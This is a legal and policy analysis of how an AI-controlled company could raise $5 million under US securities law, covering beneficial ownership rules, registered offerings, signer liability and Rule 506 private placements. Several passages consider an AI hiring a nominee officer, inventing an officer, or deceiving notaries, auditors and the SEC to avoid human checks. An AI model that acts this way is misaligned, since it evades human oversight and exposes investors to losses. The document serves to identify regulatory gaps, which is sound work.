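*Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) describes how banks that follow the FATF standard identify a company's beneficial owner. A bank first looks for anyone with 25 percent of the shares. If it finds nobody, or has doubts, it looks for a person who controls the company by other means. If that fails too, it names a senior manager.

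Suppose the Example company raises its $5 million by selling shares to hundreds of small investors, none of whom ends up with 25 percent. The second step also yields no name, because the AI in control is not a natural person, so the bank records the chief executive. That is reasonable if the chief executive is informed and has accepted responsibility. But a nominee satisfies the procedure just as well, and the bank may stop looking once it has a name. If the company has no human officer, the bank has no one to record, and a careful bank would probably refuse the account.

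The fallback therefore usefully identifies somebody to contact, but that person may neither own nor control the company. The fallback is also more likely to apply after a successful public fundraising, because selling shares to many people leaves fewer large owners.

Knobel proposes that the definition of a beneficial owner include any human who gains from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. He notes that Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to receive dividends. Under his definition, registers would need to collect information about companies' assets, bank accounts and payments as well as their owners' passports. He also suggests that anyone who counts as an owner this way could be liable for harm the company causes, so that at least one human would always be responsible.

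Knobel's proposal would cover a founder who gave up every vote but kept the profits. It would also cover too many other people unless lawmakers set a threshold. Everyone who bought shares in the Example company hopes to benefit financially, which raises the same worry about small investors' liability as the Algorithmic Corporation does. At some companies the proposal might cover nobody, because an AI that spent all its income on computing power would pay no dividends, and a company without shareholders would have nobody to pay them to. The proposal relies on humans still trying to profit from these companies, which is likely for most but not certain for all.

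In his later article for ACAMS Today, Knobel proposes a simpler rule that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it, preferably a resident of the country where it is formed. The liable human would appear in person at an official agency, such as a police station or a bank, and a licensed professional might also have to confirm that they are human. Knobel would repeat the check whenever the company changed owners, because an AI could otherwise buy a company that a human had already formed. He would suspend online formation until officials could reliably tell real video from fake.

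The rule would prohibit both the Example company with no human officer and two companies that own each other with nobody behind them. It would slow online formation for honest founders, which Knobel thinks is a small burden if the human lives nearby. He accepts that an AI might hire a nominee to appear in person, so that a human would be involved only in name. Liability might deter some people from taking the job if they understood it before they signed, but a cook who earns fifteen dollars a document could not repay investors who had lost $5 million.

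## Staff review, signatures and personal liability in a registered public offering

A company that registers its shares can sell them to anyone, in any amount. Before it receives any money, it has to satisfy an auditor, the SEC's staff and usually an underwriter. The people who sign its registration statement can lose their own savings if the document is wrong. Lu Zhang could direct a shell company without knowing anything about it, but as chief executive of a company going public, she would have had to answer far more questions and take a much larger personal risk.

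### From the first draft to the sale

The process starts with the accounts, which for a small company normally means two years of financial statements. A firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, has to audit them. The auditor must also obtain a letter, normally signed by the chief executive and finance chief, in which management accepts responsibility for the accounts and confirms that it has withheld nothing from the auditor. Even if the Example company's AI keeps excellent books, the auditor will want to know who is making these statements.

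The company then drafts Form S-1, the standard registration statement. The form describes the business, its risks and how the company will use the money. It also names the directors, executive officers and largest owners, and gives the executives' pay. A lawyer must add an opinion that the securities are legally valid.

A company may send its first draft to the SEC confidentially. The draft should include an audit report, but no officer or director has to sign the draft itself. An AI could therefore write a draft and answer the SEC staff's first comments before any human had signed it. The company needs signatures when it files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

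Lawyers and accountants in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance normally review a new issuer's registration statement and send a comment letter. They might ask how the company counts its customers, or why it left out a contract. The company replies and amends the statement, often several times. The staff check whether the company has disclosed what the rules require, but do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Once the staff have no more comments, the company asks the SEC to make the registration statement effective at a particular time, sets the price and sells the shares.

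Underwriters investigate the company during the same period. Their lawyers read its contracts and board minutes, and their bankers question its managers. The law does not require a company to use an underwriter, but without one it has to find its own buyers.

A stock exchange listing is also optional. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange generally require a majority of independent directors and an audit committee of board members, which a company with no board would find hard to meet. A $5 million offering is probably too small for either exchange. Without a listing, the Example company would have to comply with the registration rules of each state where it sold shares, as the law firm Proskauer explains.

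Lawyers usually tell clients that the first SEC comments will arrive about four weeks after they submit a draft and that the whole process will take several months. Facebook filed publicly on 1 February 2012, and its shares began trading 107 days later. A company can also stop and wait for a better market. Reddit announced in December 2021 that it had submitted a confidential draft, but it did not list until March 2024. Even Facebook's pace would be too slow for an AI that needed computing power within weeks.

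### The 20-day clock

Under Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, a registration statement takes effect on the twentieth day after filing and does not need SEC approval. An amendment normally restarts the count, and the SEC can agree to an earlier date.

Companies almost always include a "delaying amendment" in the filing, a paragraph that postpones effectiveness until the company removes it or the SEC sets a date. The delay gives the staff time to comment and lets the company choose the day it prices the shares. A company that removes the paragraph can sell after 20 days even if the staff still have questions.

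The SEC can respond with a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or omits something the rules require. It can also open an examination to decide whether a stop order is justified. Either step depends on staff noticing the problem, ideally before the company sells its shares.

The government shutdown in autumn 2025 showed that companies will let their registration statements take effect automatically, 20 days after filing, when they have to. From 1 October to 12 November, most of the SEC's staff were on leave and could not review new filings or make them effective. On 9 October the Division of Corporation Finance made the automatic route more practical by saying it would not object if companies using it left the final price out of the registration statement. Otherwise a company would have had to fix its price 20 days before selling, even though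 the market could move in the meantime.

Several companies then went public this way, including the drug developer MapLight Therapeutics in late October and, a few days later, the travel software company Navan, which raised about $923 million. Investors were evidently willing to buy shares without the SEC's usual final step. But these companies still had auditors, underwriters, a stock exchange and directors who signed the registration statement. The route also suited companies that had already dealt with most of the staff's comments.

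An AI-controlled company could therefore avoid waiting for the staff to finish their review, but it would still need the audit and the signatures. It might also care less about its reputation with the SEC than an ordinary company does, particularly if it planned to raise money only once.

The staff can also choose not to review a filing. In March 2026 American Fusion (2026) announced that the staff would not review the Form 10 it had filed 11 days earlier. A Form 10 makes a company subject to regular reporting duties but does not register an offering, and it takes effect automatically after 60 days. American Fusion wrote in its headline that the SEC "clears" the filing, which investors could easily mistake for approval.

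### Who has to sign

Section 6(a) of the Securities Act requires signatures from the issuer, its principal executive officer, its principal financial officer, its comptroller or principal accounting officer, and a majority of its directors. One person can hold all these posts if state law allows it. The Example company could therefore meet the requirement with a single human who was its only director and, at least on paper, ran its business and finances.

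If a company has no board, a majority of the "persons or board having the power of management" must sign the registration statement. Congress probably included this phrase for partnerships and other businesses without directors, but it is unclear how it applies to a company that an AI manages, because the AI has the power of management but is not a person. In Bayern's pair of LLCs, each company is a legal person and might formally manage the other, but each can sign only through somebody acting for it.

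Funds that own gold or bitcoin show how the SEC handles issuers without officers. SPDR Gold Trust has no directors or executives, so officers of the company that sponsors it sign its registration statement. Similarly, when a limited partnership has a corporate general partner, Form S-1 requires signatures from the general partner's directors. A company without officers can therefore register, but only because the SEC can trace the chain of companies to a human being. If the companies in the chain led only to one another, the SEC would have good reason to reject the filing.

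The public version of the registration statement shows only typed names. Each signer must also sign a separate page, by hand or electronically. The company keeps this page for five years and gives it to the SEC if asked. Before signing electronically, a signer must sign a document by hand agreeing that an electronic signature is as binding as a written one. The signing software must then check a credential that confirms the individual's identity.

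These rules make it easier to prove later who signed, but do little to stop a forgery on the day of filing because the company keeps the evidence. Section 6(a) makes it a violation to add someone's signature without their authority, but it allows a director to authorise someone else to sign. Many directors do this to avoid signing every amendment. A nominee could give that authority once and never see the final document.

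### Accounts on EDGAR

Companies file through EDGAR, the SEC's online system. To open an account, a company submits an application with the notarised signature of an individual authorised to act for it. Since September 2025, each person who files has had to sign in with a personal account on Login.gov, the government's login service, and pass a second check, such as entering a code sent to a phone. Most companies need at least two individuals to administer their account, but one is enough if the same person is the only owner, director and officer.

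An ordinary Login.gov account does not require a passport or driving licence, so the notary is the main check on identity. EDGAR also accepts filings directly from other software once a company's administrators have authorised the connection, so an AI could submit documents at any hour without logging in as a person. The SEC introduced the new system mainly to prevent people from misusing other companies' accounts, and it is less suited to finding out who runs a company.

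### What executives certify

After a company completes a registered offering, it must file annual and quarterly reports for at least the rest of that financial year, and usually longer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify these reports personally.

Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the procedures that bring important information to them, that they have evaluated those procedures, and that they have told the auditor about any serious weakness or fraud involving managers. SEC rules do not let anyone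 else sign for them, even with a power of attorney.

These statements partly describe what the signer has done. A nominee who certifies "I have reviewed" a report without ever opening it knows that the statement is false, even if every figure in the report is correct. The SEC can bring a civil case over a false certification, and more general criminal laws may apply to a deliberate lie.

Section 906 requires a second certificate stating that the report complies with the Securities Exchange Act and fairly presents the company's finances. Under the same section, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is also wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

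Prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew, which can be difficult even when the fraud is enormous. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under this law. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he said they had hidden the fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005. An executive who left everything to an AI could also claim not to have known about a fraud, and a jury would perhaps find that easier to believe.

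### Section 11 and the directors of BarChris

Investors have an easier claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue everyone who signed it, every director, the underwriters, and experts such as the auditor for the parts they certified. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

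Suppose the Example company sells 500,000 shares at $10 each, and the price falls to $4 after investors learn that the registration statement was false. Someone who still holds 1,000 shares when suing could claim up to $6,000, and all the buyers together could claim up to $3 million. The defendants can reduce the amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

The company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. The other defendants can avoid liability by showing due diligence, meaning they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the document was true. If an expert such as an auditor certified part of the document, people other than that expert need only show that they had no reasonable grounds to think that part false.

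*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.* (1968) is the classic case on this defence. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds in 1961 with a registration statement that overstated its orders and did not say that many customers were behind on their payments. It went bankrupt the next year. A federal court in New York held that none of the directors or underwriters had a complete due diligence defence.

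The judge held two company founders with little education liable as directors, even though he thought they might not have understood the prospectus or even read it. Another director, a banker named Auslander, joined the board shortly before the offering. He asked about BarChris's reputation, accepted its managers' assurances, and signed a signature page without realising that it belonged to a registration statement. The court excused him only for the figures that the auditor had certified.

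This makes ignorance a weak defence for a nominee. The case also suggests that a court might reject the defence of an informed officer who asked the AI whether the registration statement was true and accepted its answer. BarChris's underwriters lost largely because they relied on what its managers told them without checking important contracts. An officer would similarly need evidence that did not come from the AI, such as bank statements, calls to customers and the contracts themselves.

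### What the WorldCom directors paid

Section 11 can cost directors their own money even when their company has insurance. WorldCom, a telephone company, went bankrupt in 2002 after overstating its profits by billions of dollars. Investors who had bought its bonds sued the directors, underwriters and auditor. In 2005, twelve former outside directors, who were not employees of the company, agreed to pay $24.75 million of their own money as part of a larger settlement. The New York State pension fund, which led the case, had insisted that the directors pay personally. The underwriting banks paid about $6 billion.

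In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the law professors Black, Cheffins and Klausner found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves. Insurers usually pay instead. An insurer would probably ask how an AI-controlled company makes decisions before agreeing to cover its directors. A candidate with significant savings would be unwise to join the board without that cover.

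Investors who could collect nothing from a nominee might still recover from the auditor or underwriter, so auditors and underwriters have a strong reason to find out who runs the company. Investors could also sue a founder who controlled the company from behind the scenes, because Section 15 of the Act makes anyone who controls a liable person liable too, unless the controlling person had no reason to know of the problem.

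### American CryptoFed's attempt to register

American CryptoFed, the Wyoming DAO, is a useful test case because it tried to register its tokens while claiming to have no managers. People ran it, not an AI. It planned a monetary system without inflation, based on a payment token called Ducat and a voting token called Locke. In September 2021 it filed a Form 10 and then a Form S-1 for both tokens.

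The SEC's staff called American CryptoFed's organisers 17 days after receiving its S-1 and sent letters four days later. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Registration Statement of American CryptoFed DAO LLC* (2023), the filing lacked financial statements, a legal opinion on the tokens, and information about executives' pay, major owners and important contracts. American CryptoFed replied that it had no assets, debts or income, so there was nothing to audit, and that a DAO had no hierarchy, directors or management to describe.

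The first part of this reply was weak. SEC officials testified that new companies with no assets or revenue still provide audited accounts. The SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Proposed Findings and Brief* (2023) also cited likely assets and costs, including licensed intellectual property and a $150,000 salary for the chief executive. Xiaomeng Zhou, one of the organisers, called the demand for an audit a "Catch-22" because no accountant could audit the tokens before anyone had used them, according to Cowboy State Daily's *SEC Commission Suspends Registration of Wyoming's First Legally Registered DAO* (2023).

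He had a practical problem even if the legal argument was poor. The one auditing firm that American CryptoFed approached had refused the work, citing a lack of SEC guidance. Auditors might also be reluctant to work for an AI-controlled company, and a refusal would end the process without any official having to decide whether an AI may run an issuer.

The DAO also claimed to have no management. Zhou and Scott Moeller, another organiser, said they called themselves officers only so that they could represent the DAO before the SEC. The SEC's lawyers argued that the two men plainly exercised control, so it was misleading to call the organisation decentralised. The DAO's only member was MShift, a Delaware corporation that paid the DAO's bills but no longer had any employees or revenue.

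The administrative judge, Carol Fox Foelak, found the explanations for the missing information unconvincing. But she issued a stop order because the accounts and legal opinion were missing, so she did not have to decide whether a company that truly had no managers could ever register. She also held that good faith was no defence to a stop order. The SEC's lawyers had argued that American CryptoFed misled readers by registering the tokens as securities while denying that they were securities, but the judge found that the lawyers had not proved this.

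The hearing also showed that questioning can quickly expose an officer who does not understand the business. Moeller was the DAO's president, yet he told questioners to "talk to Zhou" more than sixty times during two days of testimony. The judge noted that he had no independent understanding of many questions about the organisation. Moeller may not have been a nominee, but a nominee chief executive of an AI-controlled company would probably answer much as he did, and might have no one like Zhou to refer questions to.

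After the first phone call, American CryptoFed insisted on communicating with the staff in writing. The judge considered this partly reasonable because Zhou was not a native English speaker and Moeller could not answer many questions himself. An AI would be good at answering comment letters, so a company that always refused to let the staff speak to its chief executive would deserve more suspicion than American CryptoFed did.

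### How the case ended

The Form 10 had no delaying amendment and would have taken effect on 15 November 2021, according to Proskauer's *SEC Halts DAO's Registration of Two Stable Tokens as Securities*, so the SEC began proceedings against it five days earlier. The SEC had more time to act on the S-1 because it had a delaying amendment.

In May 2022 American CryptoFed said it would start distributing Locke tokens that summer. It then asked to withdraw the S-1, and the SEC refused. American CryptoFed later threatened to remove the delaying amendment so that the S-1 would take effect in 20 days. It repeated the threat three times in October and November. On 18 November 2022 the SEC began the proceeding that led to the judge's stop order in May 2023.

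That order never became final. SEC's *Administrative Proceeding File No. 3-21243* lists the agency's agreement to review the decision, followed by repeated extensions of time. The SEC's policy on crypto had changed by 2 February 2026, when it let American CryptoFed withdraw both filings and dismissed the cases as moot. The SEC did not say who was right in its *Order Dismissing Proceedings* (2026), so the judge's reasoning is informative but does not bind the SEC in a future case about a company without managers.

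American CryptoFed still could not sell its tokens freely. On 6 March 2026 a Wyoming court barred it from issuing Locke tokens without registering them under state law, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Applauds Wyoming District Court's Decision Granting Summary Judgment* (2026). In June American CryptoFed (2026) announced that it had filed a new Form 10 for Locke. The filing could take effect automatically on 17 August if the SEC did not object, according to bitbank's *CryptoFed、LockeトークンのSEC登録に前進*. Even if it took effect, the Form 10 would not register a public sale of the tokens.

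In the almost five years between the first Form 10 and that date, the organisers never obtained an effective registration for a sale. Much of the delay was avoidable. They worked without a lawyer and, according to Bloomberg Law's *In DAO v. Bureaucratic Formalities, Bureaucracy Wins*, deliberately left out the financial statements. A capable AI would probably have read the instructions and hired an auditor, if it could find one willing to take the job.

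### The May 2026 proposals

The SEC's proposed reforms would help companies most after their first offering. A public company can sometimes use Form S-3, a shorter registration statement that relies on its existing reports. It can also register securities in advance and sell them when the market is favourable, in what is called a shelf offering. A company must normally have filed reports for a year before using the form, and small companies face limits on how much they can sell. The proposal would remove both restrictions.

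Companies with shares on a national exchange and at least a year of reporting could also file shelf registrations that take effect automatically. About 74 percent of reporting companies would qualify, compared with 36 percent under the existing rules for the largest issuers, according to Proskauer. The staff would therefore review fewer offerings before they began, and an AI-controlled company that had completed a first listing could later raise more money quickly without such a review.

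Juarez and colleagues report that the SEC estimates companies save $388,106 per filing by moving from Form S-1 to Form S-3. They also see a case for keeping the one-year wait for Form S-3, because new public companies are still learning to produce reliable quarterly reports. That argument seems stronger for an AI-controlled company, since a year of reports would give investors some evidence of whether its human officers could supervise the AI.

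The proposal would not let shell companies or issuers of penny stocks use Form S-3. Penny stocks are, broadly, low-priced shares that do not trade on a major exchange, and the Example company might issue them. The company could still benefit from another change, in which the SEC would exempt every registered offering from state registration, even if the shares were unlisted. States could still pursue fraud, but they could no longer require offerings to be registered with them first, as Wyoming required of American CryptoFed.

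A companion proposal would reduce checks after an offering. Under it, about 81 percent of public companies would not need an auditor to confirm that their financial controls worked (SEC, 2026). A separate proposal would let companies report twice a year instead of every quarter. The law firm Fenwick expects the SEC to adopt it for at least some companies (*Securities Law Update*, 2026). Executives at companies that switched would certify two regular reports a year instead of four.

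The proposed reforms would make it cheaper to be a public company, but a company would still need a human signature to go public. Neither Proskauer nor Fenwick lists any change to who signs a registration statement. Section 6(a) is a statute, so the SEC could relax it only by creating an exemption, and nothing in the proposals suggests that it wants to. A first-time issuer would also still file a Form S-1 and normally face staff review.

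### The three variants in a registered offering

The Example company could register lawfully with an informed officer. That officer could be its only director and sign in every required capacity, as long as the registration statement explained that an AI made the decisions. Compliance would be harder after registration, because Section 302 would require the officer to evaluate whether important information reached them. They could not do this honestly if the AI could hide a lost customer or a large payment. They would need direct access to the bank accounts and someone other than the AI to test its records.

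Cost is also a serious obstacle, because legal and audit fees could use up a large part of $5 million and the company would then have to pay for regular reports. The informed officer would probably advise it to use an exemption.

A nominee officer can supply every signature, and Form S-1 includes no check on whether the signer makes decisions. If the auditor and underwriter do not ask about this, the offering may succeed. But if a court found it misleading to present the nominee as the person in charge, the company would be liable to investors regardless of what the nominee knew. The nominee would need a due diligence defence to avoid personal liability, and that defence is not available to someone who investigated nothing.

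A company with no human officer could prepare most of the paperwork but could not lawfully complete it, because nobody could sign as principal executive officer, appear before a notary to open the EDGAR account or certify the later reports. Waiting out the 20-day period would not make up for the missing signatures, and the SEC could issue a stop order. The AI could invent an officer, but it would have to deceive the notary and the auditor as well as the SEC. Hiring a real person, or looking for a way to raise money that requires fewer signatures, would be easier.

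## Private placements under Rule 506

A private placement under Rule 506 would cost the Example company far less than going public. In a survey cited in the SEC's August 2026 crypto release, companies spent an average of $5.2 million on an initial public offering, not counting underwriters' fees. That is more than the Example company wants to raise, though a $5 million public offering would cost less than the average. Under Rule 506, the company may raise any amount, SEC staff do not review the offering, and the only document the SEC requires is a short notice, due 15 days after the first sale.

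Rule 506 is part of Regulation D, the SEC's rules for limited offerings. Companies and funds raise more money under it than in registered offerings, with about $1.56 trillion compared with about $1.2 trillion in 2019, according to the SEC. Hedge funds, private equity funds and similar pools raised most of the Rule 506 money. The Rule 506 totals are probably too low, because some issuers never file a notice of the offering and others do not update it.

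The crypto release has newer figures for issuers that are more like the Example company. SEC economists searched the notices for words such as "token" and "crypto" and found 682 offerings by 581 issuers between 2017 and 2024. The number of offerings fell from 282 in 2018 to 51 in 2023, then rose to 75 in 2024. Together the offerings raised about $4.7 billion. The average offering raised $7.4 million from about 67 investors, but the median amount was $1.2 million. The Example company's $5 million is therefore a realistic target, but most of these issuers raised less.

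### Rule 506(b) and Rule 506(c)

An issuer can choose between two versions of the exemption. The table follows the text of *Regulation D* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, as of July 2026.

| | Rule 506(b) | Rule 506(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Buyers | Accredited investors, plus up to 35 others in any 90 days who can judge the risks, alone or with an adviser | Accredited investors only |
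| Checks on buyers | The issuer must reasonably believe that each buyer qualifies | The issuer must take reasonable steps to verify that each buyer is accredited |
| Required disclosure | None to accredited investors; business information and financial statements to anyone else | None |

Under both versions of Rule 506, buyers of shares in a company that does not report to the SEC must normally wait a year before reselling them freely. An investor who learns after a month that an AI runs the company may be unable to sell.

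Rule 506(b) suits founders who already know investors. The ban on advertising covers any general appeal to the public, and an issuer usually shows that it made no such appeal by proving that it or its broker already knew the buyers. An AI that sells bookkeeping software may know thousands of customers but very few investors. If it made one public post asking for money, it could lose the exemption for the whole offering, including sales to people who never saw the post. Regulation D excuses some minor mistakes, but not that one. The buyers could then sue to get their money back.

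Rule 506(c) suits an AI better, because an AI can write to thousands of strangers and answer all their replies. This gives it a clear advantage in high-volume outreach. According to the SEC's *Report on the 45th Annual Forum* (2026), speakers at the March 2026 small business forum thought that early-stage fundraising depends on both such outreach and personal rapport.

Switching to Rule 506(b) seldom lets a company that has advertised sell to people it cannot verify as accredited investors, because it found those people through advertising, which Rule 506(b) prohibits. In 2026 SEC staff published guidance on a Rule 506(c) offering followed by a Rule 506(b) offering, and Proskauer reads it as tightening verification in practice.

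### Who counts as an accredited investor

The income test for individuals ($200,000, or $300,000 with a spouse or partner) applies to each of the last two years, and the person must reasonably expect to earn as much this year. The $1 million net worth test can include a spouse or partner's wealth but excludes the person's main home. Holders of certain securities licences also qualify, as do the issuer's directors and executive officers.

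The SEC set the accredited investor thresholds of $200,000 in income and $1 million in net worth in 1982 and has never raised them for inflation. Its staff estimated in 2023 that more than 18 percent of American households qualified, up from less than 2 percent in 1983. Many of these households consist of retired people with savings and no experience of judging a start-up.

A corporation, partnership or LLC qualifies as an accredited investor if it has total assets above $5 million and was not formed just to buy the securities on offer. Banks, insurance companies and registered brokers qualify whatever their size. Most other kinds of entity need investments worth more than $5 million. An entity can also qualify if all its owners are accredited.

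The rules are stricter for trusts and for family offices, which manage a wealthy family's money. Both must have $5 million and a person with enough financial knowledge to direct the purchase.

### An AI-controlled company as the buyer

An AI cannot be an accredited investor, because the income and net worth tests apply only to natural persons. A company it controls can be one, because the test for corporations and LLCs depends on their assets and not on who makes their decisions.

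The Example company could pass that test once it had raised its $5 million, if it still had the money and owned anything else of value. It could then buy shares in another company's private placement.

An AI would have more trouble using a trust, because an AI is not a "person" who can direct the purchase. It might appoint a company as trustee and argue that the company is the sophisticated person, since securities law counts companies as persons. It is also doubtful that the structures Bayern and LoPucki describe would pass the test based on owners. If two LLCs own each other, each is accredited only if the other is. An LLC with no members has no unaccredited owners, but a judge is unlikely to accept that as proof of wealth.

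AI-controlled companies with enough assets could finance one another without a human on either side of the sale. An AI buyer might examine the seller's accounts more thoroughly than most people would, but it would have little reason to care whether a human controlled the seller. If the investment failed, the buyer's shareholders and lenders could still lose money.

### Checking the buyers

Regulation D lists several ways to verify an individual's accredited investor status under Rule 506(c). The issuer can review two years of tax forms, or recent bank statements together with a credit report. It can also get written confirmation from a registered broker or investment adviser, a lawyer or an accountant. Once an issuer has verified someone, it can usually rely on that person's written statement that they still qualify for the next five years.

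An AI could do all of this without human help except the confirmation letter, which it could pay for. The rule requires the company to find out about its investors, but nobody has to investigate the company in a similar way.

Issuers long preferred to avoid these checks because wealthy people dislike sending their tax returns to a company they have only just heard of. Rule 506(c) accounted for 3 percent of the money raised under Rule 506 from 2013 to 2016, according to the law firm Choate (2025), and about 4 percent in 2019.

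On 12 March 2025, SEC staff accepted a simpler method of verifying that investors are accredited, which the law firm Latham & Watkins had proposed six days earlier, as Cahill's *SEC Staff Issues No Action Letter Addressing Accredited Investor Status Verification* (2025) reports. The issuer sets a minimum investment of $200,000 for individuals or $1 million for legal entities. Each buyer states in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the investment. The issuer can't use this method if it actually knows that either statement is false, according to the law firm Dechert.

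The method covers individuals who qualify by income or net worth and most kinds of entity. Choate notes that it does not cover people who qualify through a professional certification. Proskauer's *SEC Eases Verification Burdens in Rule 506(c)* points out that the letter gives only the staff's view, which a court need not follow.

The Example company could now verify 25 individuals by collecting 25 signed forms and 25 payments of $200,000. This is very convenient for an AI, but the high minimum also helps protect investors, because someone about to invest $200,000 has more reason to ask who runs the company than someone investing $500.

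The condition about knowledge could cause a dispute over whether a company knows what its AI has read, such as an email showing that a buyer borrowed the money for the purchase. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its human agents know, but an AI is not legally an agent. A court would probably still treat the company as knowing what was in its own records, since otherwise any company could avoid the condition by leaving the checks to software.

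### What goes on Form D

After the first sale, the company files a notice on Form D. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) has 16 items, none of which requires the company to explain how it makes decisions or to provide financial statements.

Items 1 and 2 of Form D cover the company's name, legal form, street address and telephone number. The address must be its principal place of business and cannot be a post office box. A company that exists only online might have no truthful address to give except the place where somebody handles its affairs.

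Item 3 of Form D matters most for an AI-controlled company because it requires the issuer to name its directors, its executive officers and anyone "performing similar functions". The instructions add that "title alone is not determinative", so an issuer cannot leave out a person who runs it without a formal title. But the requirement applies to persons, so the company need not list an AI that does the same job.

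The instructions give the managing members of an LLC as an example of people performing similar functions. A managing member can itself be a company, so two LLCs that own each other might each name the other, which would fill the space without identifying a human.

Item 3 also covers anyone who acted as a promoter within the past five years. Promoters are, broadly, the people who took the initiative in setting up the business. A founder who formed an LLC, put an AI in control and withdrew would still have to appear on the form if the sale took place within five years. That gives investigators a human name to start from, as long as the company reports it.

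Items 4 and 5 cover the company's industry and its revenue, which it may decline to disclose. Items 6 to 10 cover the exemption being used, the date of the first sale, whether the offering will last more than a year, the type of security and any connection with a merger. Items 11 to 15 cover the minimum investment, the amounts offered and sold, the number of investors, and the names and fees of anyone paid to find them.

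Item 16 of Form D shows how much of the money raised will go to the executive officers, directors and promoters named in Item 3, so it can reveal that a founder plans to pay himself most of it. But an AI-controlled company that plans to spend all of it on computing power can truthfully enter zero.

### Who signs, and what happens if nobody files

Under Rule 503, "a person duly authorized by the issuer" must sign Form D. The form's instructions require the signer to be an individual, but they need not be an officer. A company with no human officer could authorise an outside lawyer to sign, and the lawyer would enter that role in the title field.

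Someone who signs a Form D takes on much less legal responsibility than someone who signs a registration statement. The issuer, not the signer, certifies that it has read the notice and knows it to be true. Section 11 liability does not apply because there is no registration statement. But intentional misstatements are a federal crime, so a lawyer who signs would be wise to ask where the information came from.

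By submitting Form D, the issuer agrees that people suing it can serve papers on the SEC or on state securities officials. This solves a small problem for investors in a company that has no human to receive the papers. The issuer also certifies that past offences by people connected with it do not bar it from using the exemption.

The 15-day deadline for filing Form D runs from the day the first investor is irrevocably committed, even if the money arrives later, according to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017). An issuer that misses the deadline breaks Rule 503 but normally keeps its exemption, because the Rule 506 exemption does not depend on filing, as the SEC confirms in its crypto release.

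If a court orders an issuer to stop breaking the filing rule, Rule 507 bars that issuer from using Rule 506 again unless the SEC grants a waiver. States can also require their own notices and fees and pursue fraud, but they cannot make the issuer register a Rule 506 offering with them.

### Plans to widen the definition

More people may soon be able to buy private placements. At the March 2026 forum, participants' top recommendation for early-stage companies was to broaden the definition of accredited investor, including through an investor test. Several speakers argued that the wealth tests exclude knowledgeable people in parts of the country where incomes and living costs are low. The SEC replied that its chairman, Paul Atkins, had told staff to discuss an examination with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers.

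On 11 December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act by 302 votes to 123. The bill would let people qualify as accredited investors through education, professional credentials or experience, according to Mondaq's *US House of Representatives Passes Bill to Expand Definition of Accredited Investor*.

On 30 September 2026, the SEC proposed treating people who pass an exam or hold certain credentials as accredited investors. The effect on an AI-controlled issuer would depend on how these people invest. If they have far less money than current accredited investors, the issuer would need more of them, and few could meet a $200,000 minimum investment. But an AI might be able to check their status in seconds, since existing rules favour credentials that anyone can look up or verify independently.

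Buyers who had passed an exam might also ask better questions. But the exam would test knowledge of investing, and someone who understands diversification and share dilution may still not think to ask whether the chief executive makes any decisions.

### A $5 million raise, day by day

Suppose the Example company sells non-voting shares under Rule 506(c) and uses the $200,000 minimum.

On day 1 the AI writes a description of the business, a list of risks and a subscription agreement for buyers to sign. The company does not have to give accredited investors any particular document, but the ban on fraud covers whatever it tells them. The company also needs an EDGAR account, which requires a notarised signature. The SEC's *What is a Form D?* (2026) advises companies to apply as soon as they decide to raise money, because staff take time to process applications.

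On day 2 the AI advertises the shares and emails several thousand people who appear to be wealthy. It does not need permission to do this. Over the next ten days it answers questions, holds calls and collects the buyers' written statements.

The first investor signs a binding agreement on day 12 and pays two days later. Rule 506 does not require the company to hold the money until the offering closes, so the company can spend it on computing time the same day unless it has promised investors otherwise.

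Form D is due on day 27. By day 40 the company has signed up its 25th investor and raised its $5 million. It does not have to tell the SEC that the offering is over. If it were still selling after a year, it would have to update the form annually.

Forty days is optimistic for an unknown company. Angel investors, wealthy individuals who back young companies, invested $18 billion in 55,000 businesses in 2024, according to the SEC's forum report, an average of about $327,000 per business. The Example company wants about 15 times that average, and finding willing buyers will probably take longer than any legal step.

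### What would stop each variant

Nothing in Rule 506 prevents a company from raising money if it has an officer who knows that an AI controls it. The officer can sign Form D, be named in Item 3 and use the space for clarifications to explain that an AI makes the decisions. Some investors will refuse, and others may want the right to remove the AI or a human on the board before they invest. The officer can negotiate these terms openly.

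The company with a nominee officer can also complete every step. The nominee holds the title, so the entry in Item 3 is literally correct. A prosecutor or investor would have to argue that the entry was misleading because it lacked an explanation. SEC staff do not review the offering, so a challenge would probably have to start with a complaint.

Investors could find out whether an AI controls the company by questioning the nominee the way the SEC's lawyers questioned American CryptoFed's president. A video call would be a weak test, because the nominee could read out answers that the AI wrote during the conversation. Investors would learn more by meeting the nominee in person, speaking to contractors and asking who can move money out of the company's bank account.

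They would often have to do this without professional help. A registered broker would have its own duty to investigate the company, but issuers paid a placement agent or finder in only about 8 percent of the crypto-related offerings in the SEC's sample. Between 2009 and 2017, companies other than funds used an intermediary in about 20 percent of their Regulation D offerings.

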